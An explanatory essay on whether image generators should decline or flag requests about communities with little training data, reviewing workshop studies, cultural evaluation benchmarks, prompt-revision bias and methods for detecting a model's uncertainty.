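# Should image generators decline or flag requests about communities they have little data on?

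## The proposal that a generator should say what it does not know

Image generators, or text-to-image models, make pictures from written requests. Widely used examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Images and the image models in Google's Gemini. Generators do well on subjects that many people have photographed and described online. When asked about a community that is small or has few pictures online, they usually still produce a picture, but it often shows the food, clothing or faces of a larger neighbour. Some people from such communities would rather the generator declined and told the user why. They want this partly for accuracy and partly for consent, because some communities do not want a generator to depict them at all.

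A user who asks an image generator for a breakfast with canjeero, a Somali flatbread, may get chapati or the Ethiopian bread injera instead. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Back to the Communities*, a study of how people from different cultures judge generated images. A Somali user will see the mistake at once, but someone who has never eaten canjeero has no reason to suspect one.

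### The 2025 workshops

In March and April 2025 the researchers held three two-hour online workshops with 34 participants. Of these, 29 described themselves as experts in fields such as cultural studies or AI, and five took part as members of the general public. Their countries included Somalia, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico and Switzerland. Working in groups, they made images with Gemini, which the researchers chose because it required no paid subscription. Each group started from a generic prompt and added cultural detail step by step. The participants then extended a list of things that make up a culture, from hairstyles to greetings, and discussed how to judge images meant for a history book or a fantasy novel.

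During work to design a method for evaluating images, one participant suggested that a model should refuse to generate anything related to a community it cannot depict properly. The user would read either "we do not have information about this community" or a message beginning "we are not allowed", for cases where the system has no permission to depict it. Kiden and colleagues say more generally that a model without enough information about a culture should notify the user that it cannot produce the image.

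This is weak evidence of what people want. The wording comes from one person in a group that the researchers recruited largely through their own contacts. The participants were also reacting to Gemini's ordinary output, not trying out a generator that refused in this way. The workshops do provide a clear statement of what someone might want, and a second view that complicates it.

A participant from Myanmar wanted pictures of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from the west of the country. He told the group, "I tried almost every AI platform to generate it." He gave the systems what he called "a very straight prompt with the true description", but the faces and objects they produced were not Rohingya. A generator that flagged gaps in its data, as another participant suggested, would have spared him the inaccurate images, but he still would not have had the pictures he wanted.

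### Lack of information and lack of permission

The suggested refusal has two messages. One is for when the system lacks the information to draw the subject correctly, and the other is for when the community has not given permission to be depicted or to have its data used. Good photographs of canjeero with accurate captions would supply the missing information, but a generator that could draw a ceremony perfectly would still have to decline if the people who hold the ceremony had said no.

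Kiden and colleagues apply the suggestion to small communities that opt out, meaning that they choose to keep their information out of the training of AI models. In such a case both claims may be true, since the system lacks the information because the community withheld it. But one claim can also be true without the other. Nothing in the canjeero example suggests that Somalis object to pictures of their bread. And a community may keep its own archive closed while tourists and aid organisations go on publishing photographs of the community. The study's participants suspected that many of the images they saw drew on such sources. A generator trained on those photographs might depict the community plausibly even though nobody there had agreed to it.

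Studies of text systems draw a similar distinction. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates refusals due to missing ability or information from refusals due to a rule about what the system ought not to do. It found that earlier classifications and test sets had concentrated on the "should not" kind. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasons language models give for refusing into three types: a lack of capacity, which includes limits of knowledge or data; the provider's policy; and the wrongness of the request itself. In its test of 16 models on 200 harmful prompts, most models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds.

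The wording of a refusal matters because each reason places responsibility on a different party. Drawing on research into human conversation, Li and colleagues argue that claiming inability places it on the speaker, citing a rule places it on an outside authority, and objecting on moral grounds places it on the person who asked. They suggest that this may affect whether users change their request, rephrase it or stop trusting the model, although they studied the models' answers and not the users' reactions. If a generator answered a request for a Rohingya wedding in the moral language that text models use for harmful requests, it would imply that the request was improper. Refusal for lack of permission also fits their scheme poorly, because "We are not allowed" sounds like company policy, while the authority behind the rule would be the community.

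Current products decline mostly for a third reason, which is that a safety filter judges the request or the image harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes several such filters. A language model checks the prompt before generation starts, and a separate monitor examines both the generator's input and the finished picture. Each looks for violations of OpenAI's policies. Developers therefore already have a way to withhold an image, but the card describes no check for whether the generator has enough data on the subject.

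### Why a picture comes out anyway

An image generator learns from a very large number of pictures paired with text, usually captions. OpenAI says its data comes from publicly available material on the internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. In a method called diffusion, developers add random noise to a training picture and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at removing the noise, with the caption as a guide. Repeating this many times builds associations in the model between words and visual patterns. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt at each step. Some generators instead build the picture piece by piece, but they also depend on associations between words and images.

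If the word "canjeero" hardly occurs in the captions, the other words in the prompt mostly determine the picture. "Breakfast", "Somali" and "flatbread" lead towards breads that appear in far more photographs. The model produces a picture either way. It never checks the request against a list of known subjects, so a notice about missing information has to come from another part of the system.

A generator could flag what it does not know before it starts drawing, when many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt for the image model. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, call this step prompt revision. The language model may expand the prompt, translate it or change it in other ways. Users typically cannot switch the step off, and only those who reach the system through its programming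 interface, not the website, can read the revised prompt. The step is useful because people write short, vague requests, while image models work best from full and unambiguous descriptions, as *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) explains in describing the generator of that name.

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 prompts about everyday scenes, such as a living room, and submitted them both without a location and in 31 combinations of language and place. They used three commercial systems in which a language model revises the prompt, and collected the revised versions. For Finland, the language models kept adding snow, pine and birch, even when the subject was politics or advertising. For Egypt, they added pyramids and sphinxes. To test whether the additions changed the pictures, the researchers gave the original and revised prompts to two image models that have no revision step. For Australia, kangaroos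 and the outback stood out only in pictures from the revised prompts. This main experiment covered four English-speaking contexts, and even the full set of 31 included only places for which the team could find native speakers to check translations. The study therefore does not settle whether a small community would fare worse than Finland, or whether the language model has so little data on it that it would add nothing distinctive.

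Prompt revision can also hide uncertainty from the user. *Lens* (2026), which describes another image model, prints its developers' instructions for the rewriting step. These forbid the language model to ask questions, invent hidden facts, or use words such as "maybe", "possibly" and "perhaps". The rules make sense for an image model, which needs a definite scene to draw. But the language model is the only component that can put uncertainty into words, and under these rules it cannot tell the user when it is unsure what canjeero looks like.

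In *Boogu-Image-0.1*, the rewriting model already identifies unsafe requests and alters them before they reach the image model. A developer could add a check for unfamiliar subjects at the same step, though it is less clear whether that check would be reliable.

### Harms of a wrong picture and of no picture

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews how computing researchers describe the harm that automated systems do, and Kiden and colleagues borrow its terms. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, and includes stereotypes and demeaning images. Erasure is a type of representational harm in which a group's people, or the things that belong to its life, are systematically absent or under-represented. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group than for another. The people affected may feel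 shut out, have to put in extra effort, or lose the benefit of the service altogether.

Showing Ethiopian injera in place of Somali canjeero is a small case of erasure. A refusal would remove the injera, but the canjeero would still be missing. A generator that regularly declined to depict a community would also erase it, by the definition that Shelby and colleagues use, but the user would know that something was missing. Much of the disagreement over refusal is about how useful that knowledge is, and to whom. It is very useful to a teacher who might otherwise put the wrong bread in a lesson on Somalia, but less so to the Rohingya man, who already knew that the pictures were wrong.

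Quality of service raises a similar difficulty. In the workshops, participants from minority cultures needed more attempts than others to get a representative image, if they could get one at all; a breakfast from north-east India, for example, took several rounds of prompting. A prompt refusal would save that labour. It would also mean that a Swiss user gets a breakfast and a Somali user gets a message. (The same study went on to have people from eight countries score 312 images, which gives a fuller picture of how such errors look.)

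### Five responses

Kiden and colleagues close by recommending that, when a model is uncertain, the interface ask the user for clarification or present several images instead of falling back on stereotypes or Western defaults. They do not go as far as advising developers to build refusals. They also want developers to involve the affected communities early in the design and to give users a way to report bad images.

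Counting these options and the participant's suggestion, a system that receives a prompt about an unfamiliar community can respond in five ways:

- Draw silently: deliver an image without comment.
- Flag: deliver the image together with a notice that it may be wrong.
- Ask: put a question to the user before drawing.
- Look up: search for facts or reference pictures, or take them from the user, and then draw.
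- Decline: deliver no image and say so.

Showing several images is a variant of drawing, and the workshops offer a good case for it. The prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs in the North American style, and participants wanted to see breakfasts from different places so that they could pick one. That request was vague, whereas the canjeero request is quite precise but the model lacks the knowledge to fulfill it, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. Four pictures of injera would not help, although four visibly different breads might at least warn the user that the system was guessing. The recommendation does not separate these two kinds of uncertainty, and its remedies suit the vague request better.

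Asking the user has the same limit. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant decides before each picture whether anything that could matter to the user is still unclear, and asks if so. The simulated users have a complete description of the image they want and reveal a detail only when asked about it. A Somali user is in roughly that position and could explain what canjeero looks like. A teacher elsewhere who wants to show a class what Somalis eat could not, and would be relying on the generator for information it lacks.

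Looking things up has become much more practical since the workshops. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that uses live web search when making an image and can produce several images from one prompt. The agent in *ToolArtist* (2026), a research system, is instructed to search the web for information and reference images, and to treat details such as clothing and architecture as uncertain. Google's developer guide *Nano Banana image generation* explains how to let the Gemini image models search for web images and use them as visual context. Its examples are a quetzal and a butterfly. According to the guide, users can also supply up to 14 reference images.

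Looking up images might well fix the depiction of the bread. It would do less for the Rohingya participant, who complained above all about faces, because Google does not let developers use the image search to look for people. He could upload photographs himself, if he had them and their subjects did not mind. Lookup also does not settle the question of permission, since a community may not have agreed to share a picture that a search engine can find.

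Flagging keeps the image available but leaves the user to judge it. Declining removes the risk that someone mistakes injera for canjeero, but it can cause false refusals, in which the system declines a request it could have fulfilled acceptably. A rule that blocked every prompt containing the word "Rohingya" would produce many of them. News photographers have documented the refugee camps in Bangladesh at length, so a generator that fails at a close-up of a Rohingya face may still be able to draw a hillside of shelters.

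## How generators get poorly documented cultures wrong

When a generator draws injera in place of canjeero, the most likely cause is that few of its training pictures had the word "canjeero" in their captions. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find the smallest number of training images of a subject from which a model can generate recognisable images of it, which they called the imitation threshold. They could have measured it directly by training the same model repeatedly, each time with more pictures of one painter or actor. They estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single subject, so they compared many subjects in existing models instead.

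The study published as *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma and colleagues, 2025) collected 400 names in each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. For each name, the researchers counted the matching pictures in LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, and generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on that collection. A separate program scored how closely the generated images resembled the real ones. Names with few pictures had low scores, and the scores rose sharply once the number of pictures reached a threshold. The threshold ranged from 112 pictures, for classical art styles in the earlier versions of the model, to 527, for celebrities in a later one. The published version of the study gives a range of 200 to 700.

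These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2022, and the study covered faces and painting styles, not breads or ethnic groups. A generator probably needs far more pictures to depict a community than to depict a single actor, because a community's houses, weddings and clothes all look different.

What the pictures show matters as well as how many there are. Verma and colleagues found that a person or style actually appeared in only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned it. Stable Diffusion drew some people badly even though its training data held plenty of pictures of them. One celebrity appeared in 706 images but was alone in only six, and the researchers suggest that the other people made it harder for the model to connect her name with her face. A photograph of a full Somali breakfast table captioned with the name of one dish would pose the same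 problem.

### Details from neighbours and outsiders

In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rest of the prompt matters when a word has only a weak link to any picture. They drew 300 cultural artefacts across 64 countries from Wikimedia's database and sorted them into food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. They requested each artefact with varying amounts of description and asked people who identified with the culture to rate the results. For banku, a dumpling from Ghana, the prompt "banku" produced a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. A dumpling appeared only when the prompt also said that banku was a type of dumpling, and it looked generic to Ghanaians.

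The researchers scored how similar images made from an artefact's name alone were to images of its general category, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 and banku 0.49, so the model apparently connected the word "pierogi" with dumplings much more strongly than it connected "banku" with its category. More description did not always help. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator from 2023, drew the small Indian oil lamps called diyas correctly from their name. A jebena is a coffee pot, but the prompt "jebena, from Ethiopia" produced objects that did not look like pottery.

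Category words in a prompt improve the picture, but the details then come from the best documented members of the category. In an evaluation that Kiden and colleagues ran after their workshops, raters from Qazaqstan found Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese, Georgian and Russian elements in images of their country, and South Korean raters found Chinese and Japanese elements in images of theirs. Such blends are hard for outsiders to notice because most of the picture is plausible and the errors are in details such as a collar or a roof.

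A different error occurs when a model has many pictures of a place but learns a visitor's view of it because outsiders took them. Rege and colleagues cite an earlier finding that tourists took about 47% of the photographs from underrepresented countries in YFCC100M, a large public image collection. Ugandan raters in the Kiden evaluation saw only rural scenes and poor people, even in images of the capital, Kampala. One said that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". Entertainment seems to have a similar influence. Mexican raters blamed the Pixar film *Coco* for festive decorations that are not part of everyday life, and South Koreans recognised the look of television dramas. These explanations are informed guesses, because the raters could not inspect the training data of Gemini, the generator in that study.

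### The eight-country evaluation

Kiden and colleagues wrote 13 prompts, on subjects such as a person, a family, a breakfast and a birthday party, and completed each with the names of eight countries: Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Qazaqstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They ran every version three times, producing 312 images. Each country's images were rated by a member of the research team from that country and two or three other people from the same culture, with 16 outside raters in all. Before seeing the images, the raters wrote down what they expected to see and what should not be there. They then scored how well each image matched the request and reality, said whether it was stereotyped or demeaning, and recorded how it made them feel.

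The raters judged nearly 75% of the images stereotyped, and half of those demeaning. Ugandan raters called 60% of their images demeaning, while Nigerian raters called 3% demeaning. The Swiss raters called none demeaning, although they found a stereotype in every image. They explained that the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes to tourists, whereas a Ugandan rater feared that the images of her country would keep visitors away. Raters judged birthday parties the worst subject, partly because the Irish ones were shown as St Patrick's Day parties, with leprechaun hats and shamrocks. They found only 15% of the breakfast images demeaning.

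The share of demeaning images is therefore a poor measure of how accurate a generator is. A cliché about Switzerland can be just as inaccurate as one about Uganda and do less harm, because the Swiss have more say in how others see them. The study was also limited to English prompts. Gemini often returned suspiciously similar images when the researchers sent similar prompts close together, so three repetitions may not have shown the full range of images it could produce. All eight groups were nationalities, so the results give no error rate for a small minority such as the Rohingya.

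### When raters disagree

Raters from the same country often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The average across all questions ranged from 0.53 for Pakistan to −0.06 for Nigeria, slightly worse than chance. These values are rough because each country had so few raters, but the individual disagreements are informative.

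Some disagreements between raters had a factual answer. Several images showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss dress. The only Swiss German rater gave them low marks, while the French-speaking Swiss raters noticed nothing wrong. A majority vote would have passed the images and overruled the rater who knew most about the clothes.

Other disagreements had no such answer. The one woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a portrait of a Nigerian demeaning, but two of the men did not. Only the youngest rater in the South Korean group objected to faces with double eyelids, which she connected with harmful beauty standards. Irish raters who lived abroad were more bothered by how often pints of Guinness appeared than those living in Ireland.

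Calling an image "wrong" can mean that it is inaccurate or that it demeans its subject. People who know Somali food can check whether a bread is canjeero, so if a generator warned that it might have confused canjeero with injera, they could test that warning. Whether a portrait is demeaning depends on the viewer. A developer could report that some Nigerians objected to one, but the views of three people could not establish what Nigerians in general think.

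Disagreement persists in larger groups of raters. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) recruited at least 25 raters in each of ten countries and had three of them judge each image. Agreement on how well an image matched its prompt was only 0.37 on the same statistic. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and the raters' different experiences.

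### Larger and stricter tests

Unlike the Gemini study, *CulturalFrames* compares generators. Four generators produced 3,637 images from 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Raters gave each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it met both the explicit request and its unstated expectations. For instance, a picture of a Hindu wedding should include a sacred fire and a priest even if the prompt mentions only the bride and groom.

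Ratings fell below 1 in 44% of cases. Of those shortfalls, 68% involved something the prompt explicitly requested and 49% something it only implied, with some involving both. OpenAI's GPT-Image averaged 0.85 and Google's Imagen 3 averaged 0.79, while the open models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux averaged 0.66 and 0.63. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about implied elements, such as missing rituals or the wrong dress. About two thirds of the comments from raters in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned what the prompt explicitly requested. Image models make mistakes with explicit requests whatever country they depict, so the 44% does not measure cultural error alone.

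The raters in this study found stereotypes in only 10% to 16% of images, depending on the generator, compared with nearly 75% in the Gemini study. Better generators cannot be the whole explanation, since the best and worst of the four were so close. The two studies differed more in their methods. Nayak and colleagues generated one image per prompt with each generator, and they acknowledge that this makes stereotypes hard to spot, because a hut is unremarkable until it appears in every picture. The Gemini raters saw sets of images. The Gemini study also used shorter prompts, which left more for the generator to fill in.

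*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) examines single objects rather than nationalities. The researchers held workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Participants discussed real and generated pictures of two objects from their community and named the features a picture must have. The researchers turned these into short checklists, leaving out points on which participants strongly disagreed. For example, a white guide cane must be long and straight with a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick or a striped candy cane.

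A member of the research team then checked 50 images of each object, made by five generators. An image passed only if it met every item on the list.

| Object | Community | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | Blind and partially sighted people, UK | 40% |
| Braille notetaker (electronic device) | Blind and partially sighted people, UK | 8% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | Tamil Nadu | 18% |
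| Mridangam (drum) | Tamil Nadu | 10% |
| Kasavu saree | Kerala | 12% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | Kerala | 0% |

The standard is strict, since one missing feature fails an image, but it is close to what a user needs when they want the right object and not a similar one. The mistakes varied by generator. Every drum from DALL-E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion lacked the black disc on the drumhead that gives the mridangam its tone. The drums from OpenAI's later GPT-Image-1 failed mainly because of unusual decoration on the body. The checklists did not end disagreement, as workshop participants had differed over 33% of the images.

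In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how generators depict particular ethnic groups. They recruited 19 people from five African communities: the Hausa in northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, the AmaXhosa in South Africa and the Xichangana in Mozambique. Language models wrote 199 short stories about everyday life with diabetes, and a version of Flux illustrated them. The participants marked the parts of each text and picture that influenced their judgement and said whether each part was connected to their culture. They said that 26% of the marked image regions were not connected to their culture, compared with 14% of the marked text passages.

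The participants chose which regions to mark, so this does not mean that a quarter of the pictures were wrong. The gap between pictures and text may also partly reflect how the researchers made the illustrations. They generated the first picture of each story from the text and then edited it to make the next three, so a mistake in the first could carry over to the others.

In group discussions, participants described eight ways the stories failed. One was substitution, the error in the canjeero example. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa participants found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their communities. Another was omission, where a story contained no errors but also nothing specific to the community. An AmaXhosa participant called one such result "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Omission matters for the debate about refusal because a generator designed to avoid substitution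 could draw something generic instead, and people from the community might be no happier with that.

Agreement on the overall score, from 0 to 100, was again good among the Hausa participants and poor among the Xichangana participants. But the Xichangana participants gave an average score of only 24.5. They agreed that the stories were bad but differed over how bad, so people can share a judgment even when their measured agreement is low.

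How researchers look for errors also affects what they find. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India and collected over 26,000 failures. These include some that general safety categories don't cover, such as a cat's eye that Nigerian participants associated with witchcraft.

### Newer generators

Newer versions have since replaced all the generators in these ratings. Even *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a November paper on automatic scoring by communities, used GPT-Image-1 from 2025. The available evidence on the newest systems is more general. *GenOlympiad* (2026), an October test of difficult prompts, covers abilities such as accurate lettering, physical consistency and following unusual instructions. Under its strict scoring, Google's original Nano Banana got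 5.5 and the later Nano Banana Pro got 23.9. Generators are improving fast, and the better commercial models already made fewer cultural errors than the open ones in 2025. The older error rates are therefore probably higher than a current system's would be on a national culture. This is less likely to hold for a community with almost no captioned pictures, because a model can get better at following instructions without learning what canjeero looks like.

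*GenOlympiad* also shows that image quality can depend on which language model rewrites the prompt. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, rewrote the prompts, the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0. Rewriting by a weaker model made almost no difference. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep prompt revision, even though it introduces cultural errors of its own.

### Stereotypes from prompt revision

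Urman and colleagues audited prompt revision using WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts. It covers 14 areas of life, including housing, policing and fashion, in 15 languages and 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as French and Switzerland. The team sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and to Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in March and April 2026. Two of the systems refused some prompts, and the team analysed one revised version of each of the rest.

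The researchers measured how much the language model changed a scene when the user named a place. They converted each revised prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the versions with and without a place. The score is 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are the two vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the meanings move apart. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 across the three systems, so a prompt with no location produced something close to an American scene. Finland reached 0.47. A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Egypt ought to differ from one in Ohio.

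The researchers therefore also scored how narrow the additions were, by averaging the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place and the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. At least one of their ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts, whatever the subject. Examples from other countries show the same pattern. The systems added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an opposition politician in Australia, and the pyramids to one about a person doing sports in Egypt. In prompts about Mexico, they tended to add sombreros, mariachi and cactuses.

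The images narrowed too. The team tested two image models that have no revision step and calculated the same score from descriptions of the images. It rose from 0.75 for original prompts to 0.86 for revised ones in one model, and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Another language model wrote the descriptions, so its biases could have affected the scores, but it described both sets of images in the same way. India was a partial exception, because the image models produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts too. Revision added marigolds and rangoli, which are decorative floor patterns.

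To fix the errors that prompt revision causes, a developer would have to change the rewriting model or its instructions. More training pictures would not fix them. Finland and Switzerland are already well photographed, and an image model that could depict Finland perfectly would still draw snow if the revised prompt included it.

When a rewriting model has no cliché to draw on for a poorly documented subject, it may add a false detail instead. Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list the features that a good picture of each object should have. Its list for the braille notetaker included a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person and untypical of the device. If a rewriting model added that display to a prompt, a better image model would only draw the mistake more faithfully.

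## How a system could detect that it lacks information

Before a generator can tell a user that it has no information about canjeero, some part of the system has to detect the gap. *EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from insufficient or unrepresentative training data, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from vagueness in the request or from the natural variety of good answers, and more data would not reduce it.

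*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to the things a prompt names. If a user types "fis", the uncertainty is aleatoric because the picture may show a fish or a fist. If a user asks for the Japanese politician Kishida Fumio and the training data contained no pictures of him, the uncertainty is epistemic.

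In theory, a developer could separate the two by training many generators on the same data and comparing their pictures. Berry and colleagues use a standard formula that splits the total variation into two parts:

Var(x | y) = E[Var(x | y, θ)] + Var(E[x | y, θ])

Here x is the picture, y is the prompt and θ is the internal numbers of one generator. The first part is the variation among pictures from a single generator, averaged over all the generators, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the variation between the generators' average pictures, and represents epistemic uncertainty. Generators with plenty of data on a subject should draw it similarly, while generators with little data may each fill the gap differently. Few developers would pay to train several generators, since Berry and colleagues estimate that training a set of diffusion models from scratch would take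 about 150,000 hours of processor time per model.

A program that sorts photographs into categories gives each category a probability, and a low top probability can serve as a warning. A single diffusion model offers no ready equivalent, because it turns noise into a picture without calculating how probable the finished picture is. Some generators that build a picture piece by piece do calculate probabilities, but these concern small visual details rather than what the picture means. Franchi and colleagues give the example that swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes most of the pixels, but the picture still shows a zebra.

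### Comparing two images from the same prompt

The simplest method is to generate two pictures from the same prompt and treat a large difference between them as a sign of uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on language models, where consistent answers to a repeated question suggest that the model has reliable information. They measured the difference in two ways, by averaging the squared difference between pixels and by using a neural network that approximates human judgements of similarity. The method works with any generator but doubles the computation needed for each picture.

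The method was tested on four open image generators. The familiar prompts were 20,000 detailed descriptions of everyday photographs. The unfamiliar prompts described satellite images, microscope slides and close-ups of textures, which were assumed to be rare in the generators' training data. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar prompt gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

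Comparing two images mostly did worse than guessing. The average AUROC with the pixel measure was 47% for microscope slides, 39% for satellite images and 52% for textures, and with the other measure it ranged from 24% to 41%. The generators often drew unfamiliar subjects more consistently than familiar ones. One likely reason is that two good pictures of a dog can differ in pose, colour and background, while two bad pictures of a microscope slide may both be flat pink patterns.

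Two pictures from one generator show only the variation within that generator, which is the aleatoric part of the formula above. A generator that always draws injera when the prompt says "canjeero" would produce two similar pictures and pass the test.

Franchi and colleagues also tried methods that damage a finished picture and measure how differently the generator restores it. One of these needs about 50 times as much computation as generating a normal picture, and its results depended heavily on how difference was measured. For microscope slides, its AUROC was 66% when difference was measured with pixels and 22% when it was measured with the neural network.

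### Checking a caption against the prompt

Franchi and colleagues' own method, PUNC, compares meanings instead of pixels. The generator draws one picture from the prompt. A vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, then describes the picture, and a program compares this caption with the original prompt. The check adds one caption and one text comparison, but the system has to finish the picture before it can check it.

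The comparison produces two scores. In the simplest version they are:

- Recall = words shared by prompt and caption ÷ words in the prompt
- Precision = words shared by prompt and caption ÷ words in the caption

Low recall means the caption omits something the user requested, which suggests that the generator could not draw it. Low precision means the caption contains many things the user never mentioned, which suggests that the prompt was vague and the generator filled in the rest. Recall therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, and precision measures aleatoric uncertainty.

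Suppose a user types "a Somali breakfast of canjeero with honey and tea". Apart from small words, the prompt has five words to match: Somali, breakfast, canjeero, honey and tea. The first three rows of this table show invented captions for that prompt, and the last row shows one for the vague prompt "a breakfast".

| What the picture shows | Caption | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injera, honey and tea | "A breakfast of injera with honey and tea" | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
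| Injera, honey and tea | "A Somali breakfast of canjeero with honey and tea" | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Canjeero, honey and tea | "A breakfast of pancakes with honey and tea" | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Bacon and eggs | "A breakfast of bacon and eggs on a white plate" | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

In the first row, PUNC works as intended. The captioning model identifies the injera, so nothing in its caption matches the word "canjeero" and recall falls. In the last row, high recall and low precision correctly indicate a vague prompt.

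The middle rows show the method's main weakness. A captioning model with no information about canjeero may use that word for any flat, spongy bread, giving the wrong picture a perfect score. This is more likely if the model receives the prompt together with the picture, as it does in the researchers' formal description. Conversely, if the generator draws canjeero correctly but the captioning model labels it pancakes, the correct picture gets the same scores as the wrong one in the first row.

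PUNC did much better than comparing pictures in the researchers' tests. With the captioning model Molmo and a version of recall that takes word order into account, its average AUROC was 91% for microscope slides and 89% for satellite images, but only 57% for textures, which the researchers suspect the generators had seen in training. Even where it did well, PUNC would make many errors in use. When the cut-off was set to classify 95% of one group of prompts correctly, it misclassified 41% of the other group in the microscope test and 49% in the satellite test.

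PUNC detected vague prompts almost perfectly, but the test made this easy. The vague prompts were "An image of" plus one subject, while the ordinary prompts were long descriptions. A prompt of a few words can't match much of a long caption, so its precision will be low whatever the picture shows. A short but exact request such as "canjeero" would also look vague by this measure.

The choice of captioning model made a large difference. For microscope slides, replacing Molmo with LLaVA lowered the average AUROC from 91% to 69%, and replacing it with a version of Llama lowered it to 47%. Franchi and colleagues also gave Molmo a small set of real photographs of politicians. It recognised Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron every time, but it recognised Kishida, then a recent prime minister of Japan, in only 33% of his photographs. Only 55% of the pictures it labelled as the German chancellor Olaf Scholz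 showed him.

These were small models, and current ones recognise far more. But if a captioning model is trained on the same kind of web data as the generator, that data will probably lack pictures of the same communities. A better checker would need information from people who know the subject. Automatic scorers trained on community members' ratings use this idea.

### Measuring disagreement inside the model

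Berry and colleagues look for uncertainty before there is a picture to check. Their method, EMoE, uses a design known as a mixture of experts, in which a model contains several parallel components called experts. Normally, the model selects some of the experts for each prompt and blends their outputs. EMoE keeps the outputs separate. Starting from the same prompt and the same random noise, it carries each expert's output through the first denoising step and records the model's internal state halfway through the network. This gives one list of 81,920 numbers per expert. The uncertainty score is the variance across experts, averaged over the list:

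EU(y) = (1/D) × Σ Var(mᵢ,d)

D is the length of each list, and mᵢ,d is the d-th number on expert i's list. Every expert starts from the same noise, so the differences between the lists come from the experts and not from chance. The score approximates the epistemic part of the earlier formula, using the experts in place of separately trained generators.

The method adds little computing time for anyone who already has such a model. Generating a picture on the researchers' hardware took 3.58 seconds normally and 4.5 seconds with an uncertainty score. A system could also stop after the first step and save the time needed to generate the picture.

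On 40,000 English captions of everyday photographs, pictures with higher uncertainty scores matched their prompts only slightly less well. An automatic measure of the match averaged 31.6 for the quarter of prompts with the lowest uncertainty and 31.2 for the quarter with the highest. The researchers then translated 10,000 captions into Finnish, which is much rarer than English in web data. The pictures were far worse, with a match of 16.4, and uncertainty was usually higher. If one Finnish and one English prompt were picked at random, the Finnish one would have the higher uncertainty about 74% of the time (an AUROC of 0.739). Across 25 languages, those with higher average uncertainty also tended to have worse pictures, with a correlation of −0.79.

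The Finnish prompts described teddy bears and other subjects that the generator drew well in English, so these results show that EMoE can detect unfamiliar words but leave open whether it can detect unfamiliar things. The canjeero prompt has the opposite problem, since most of its words are familiar English and only the bread is unfamiliar.

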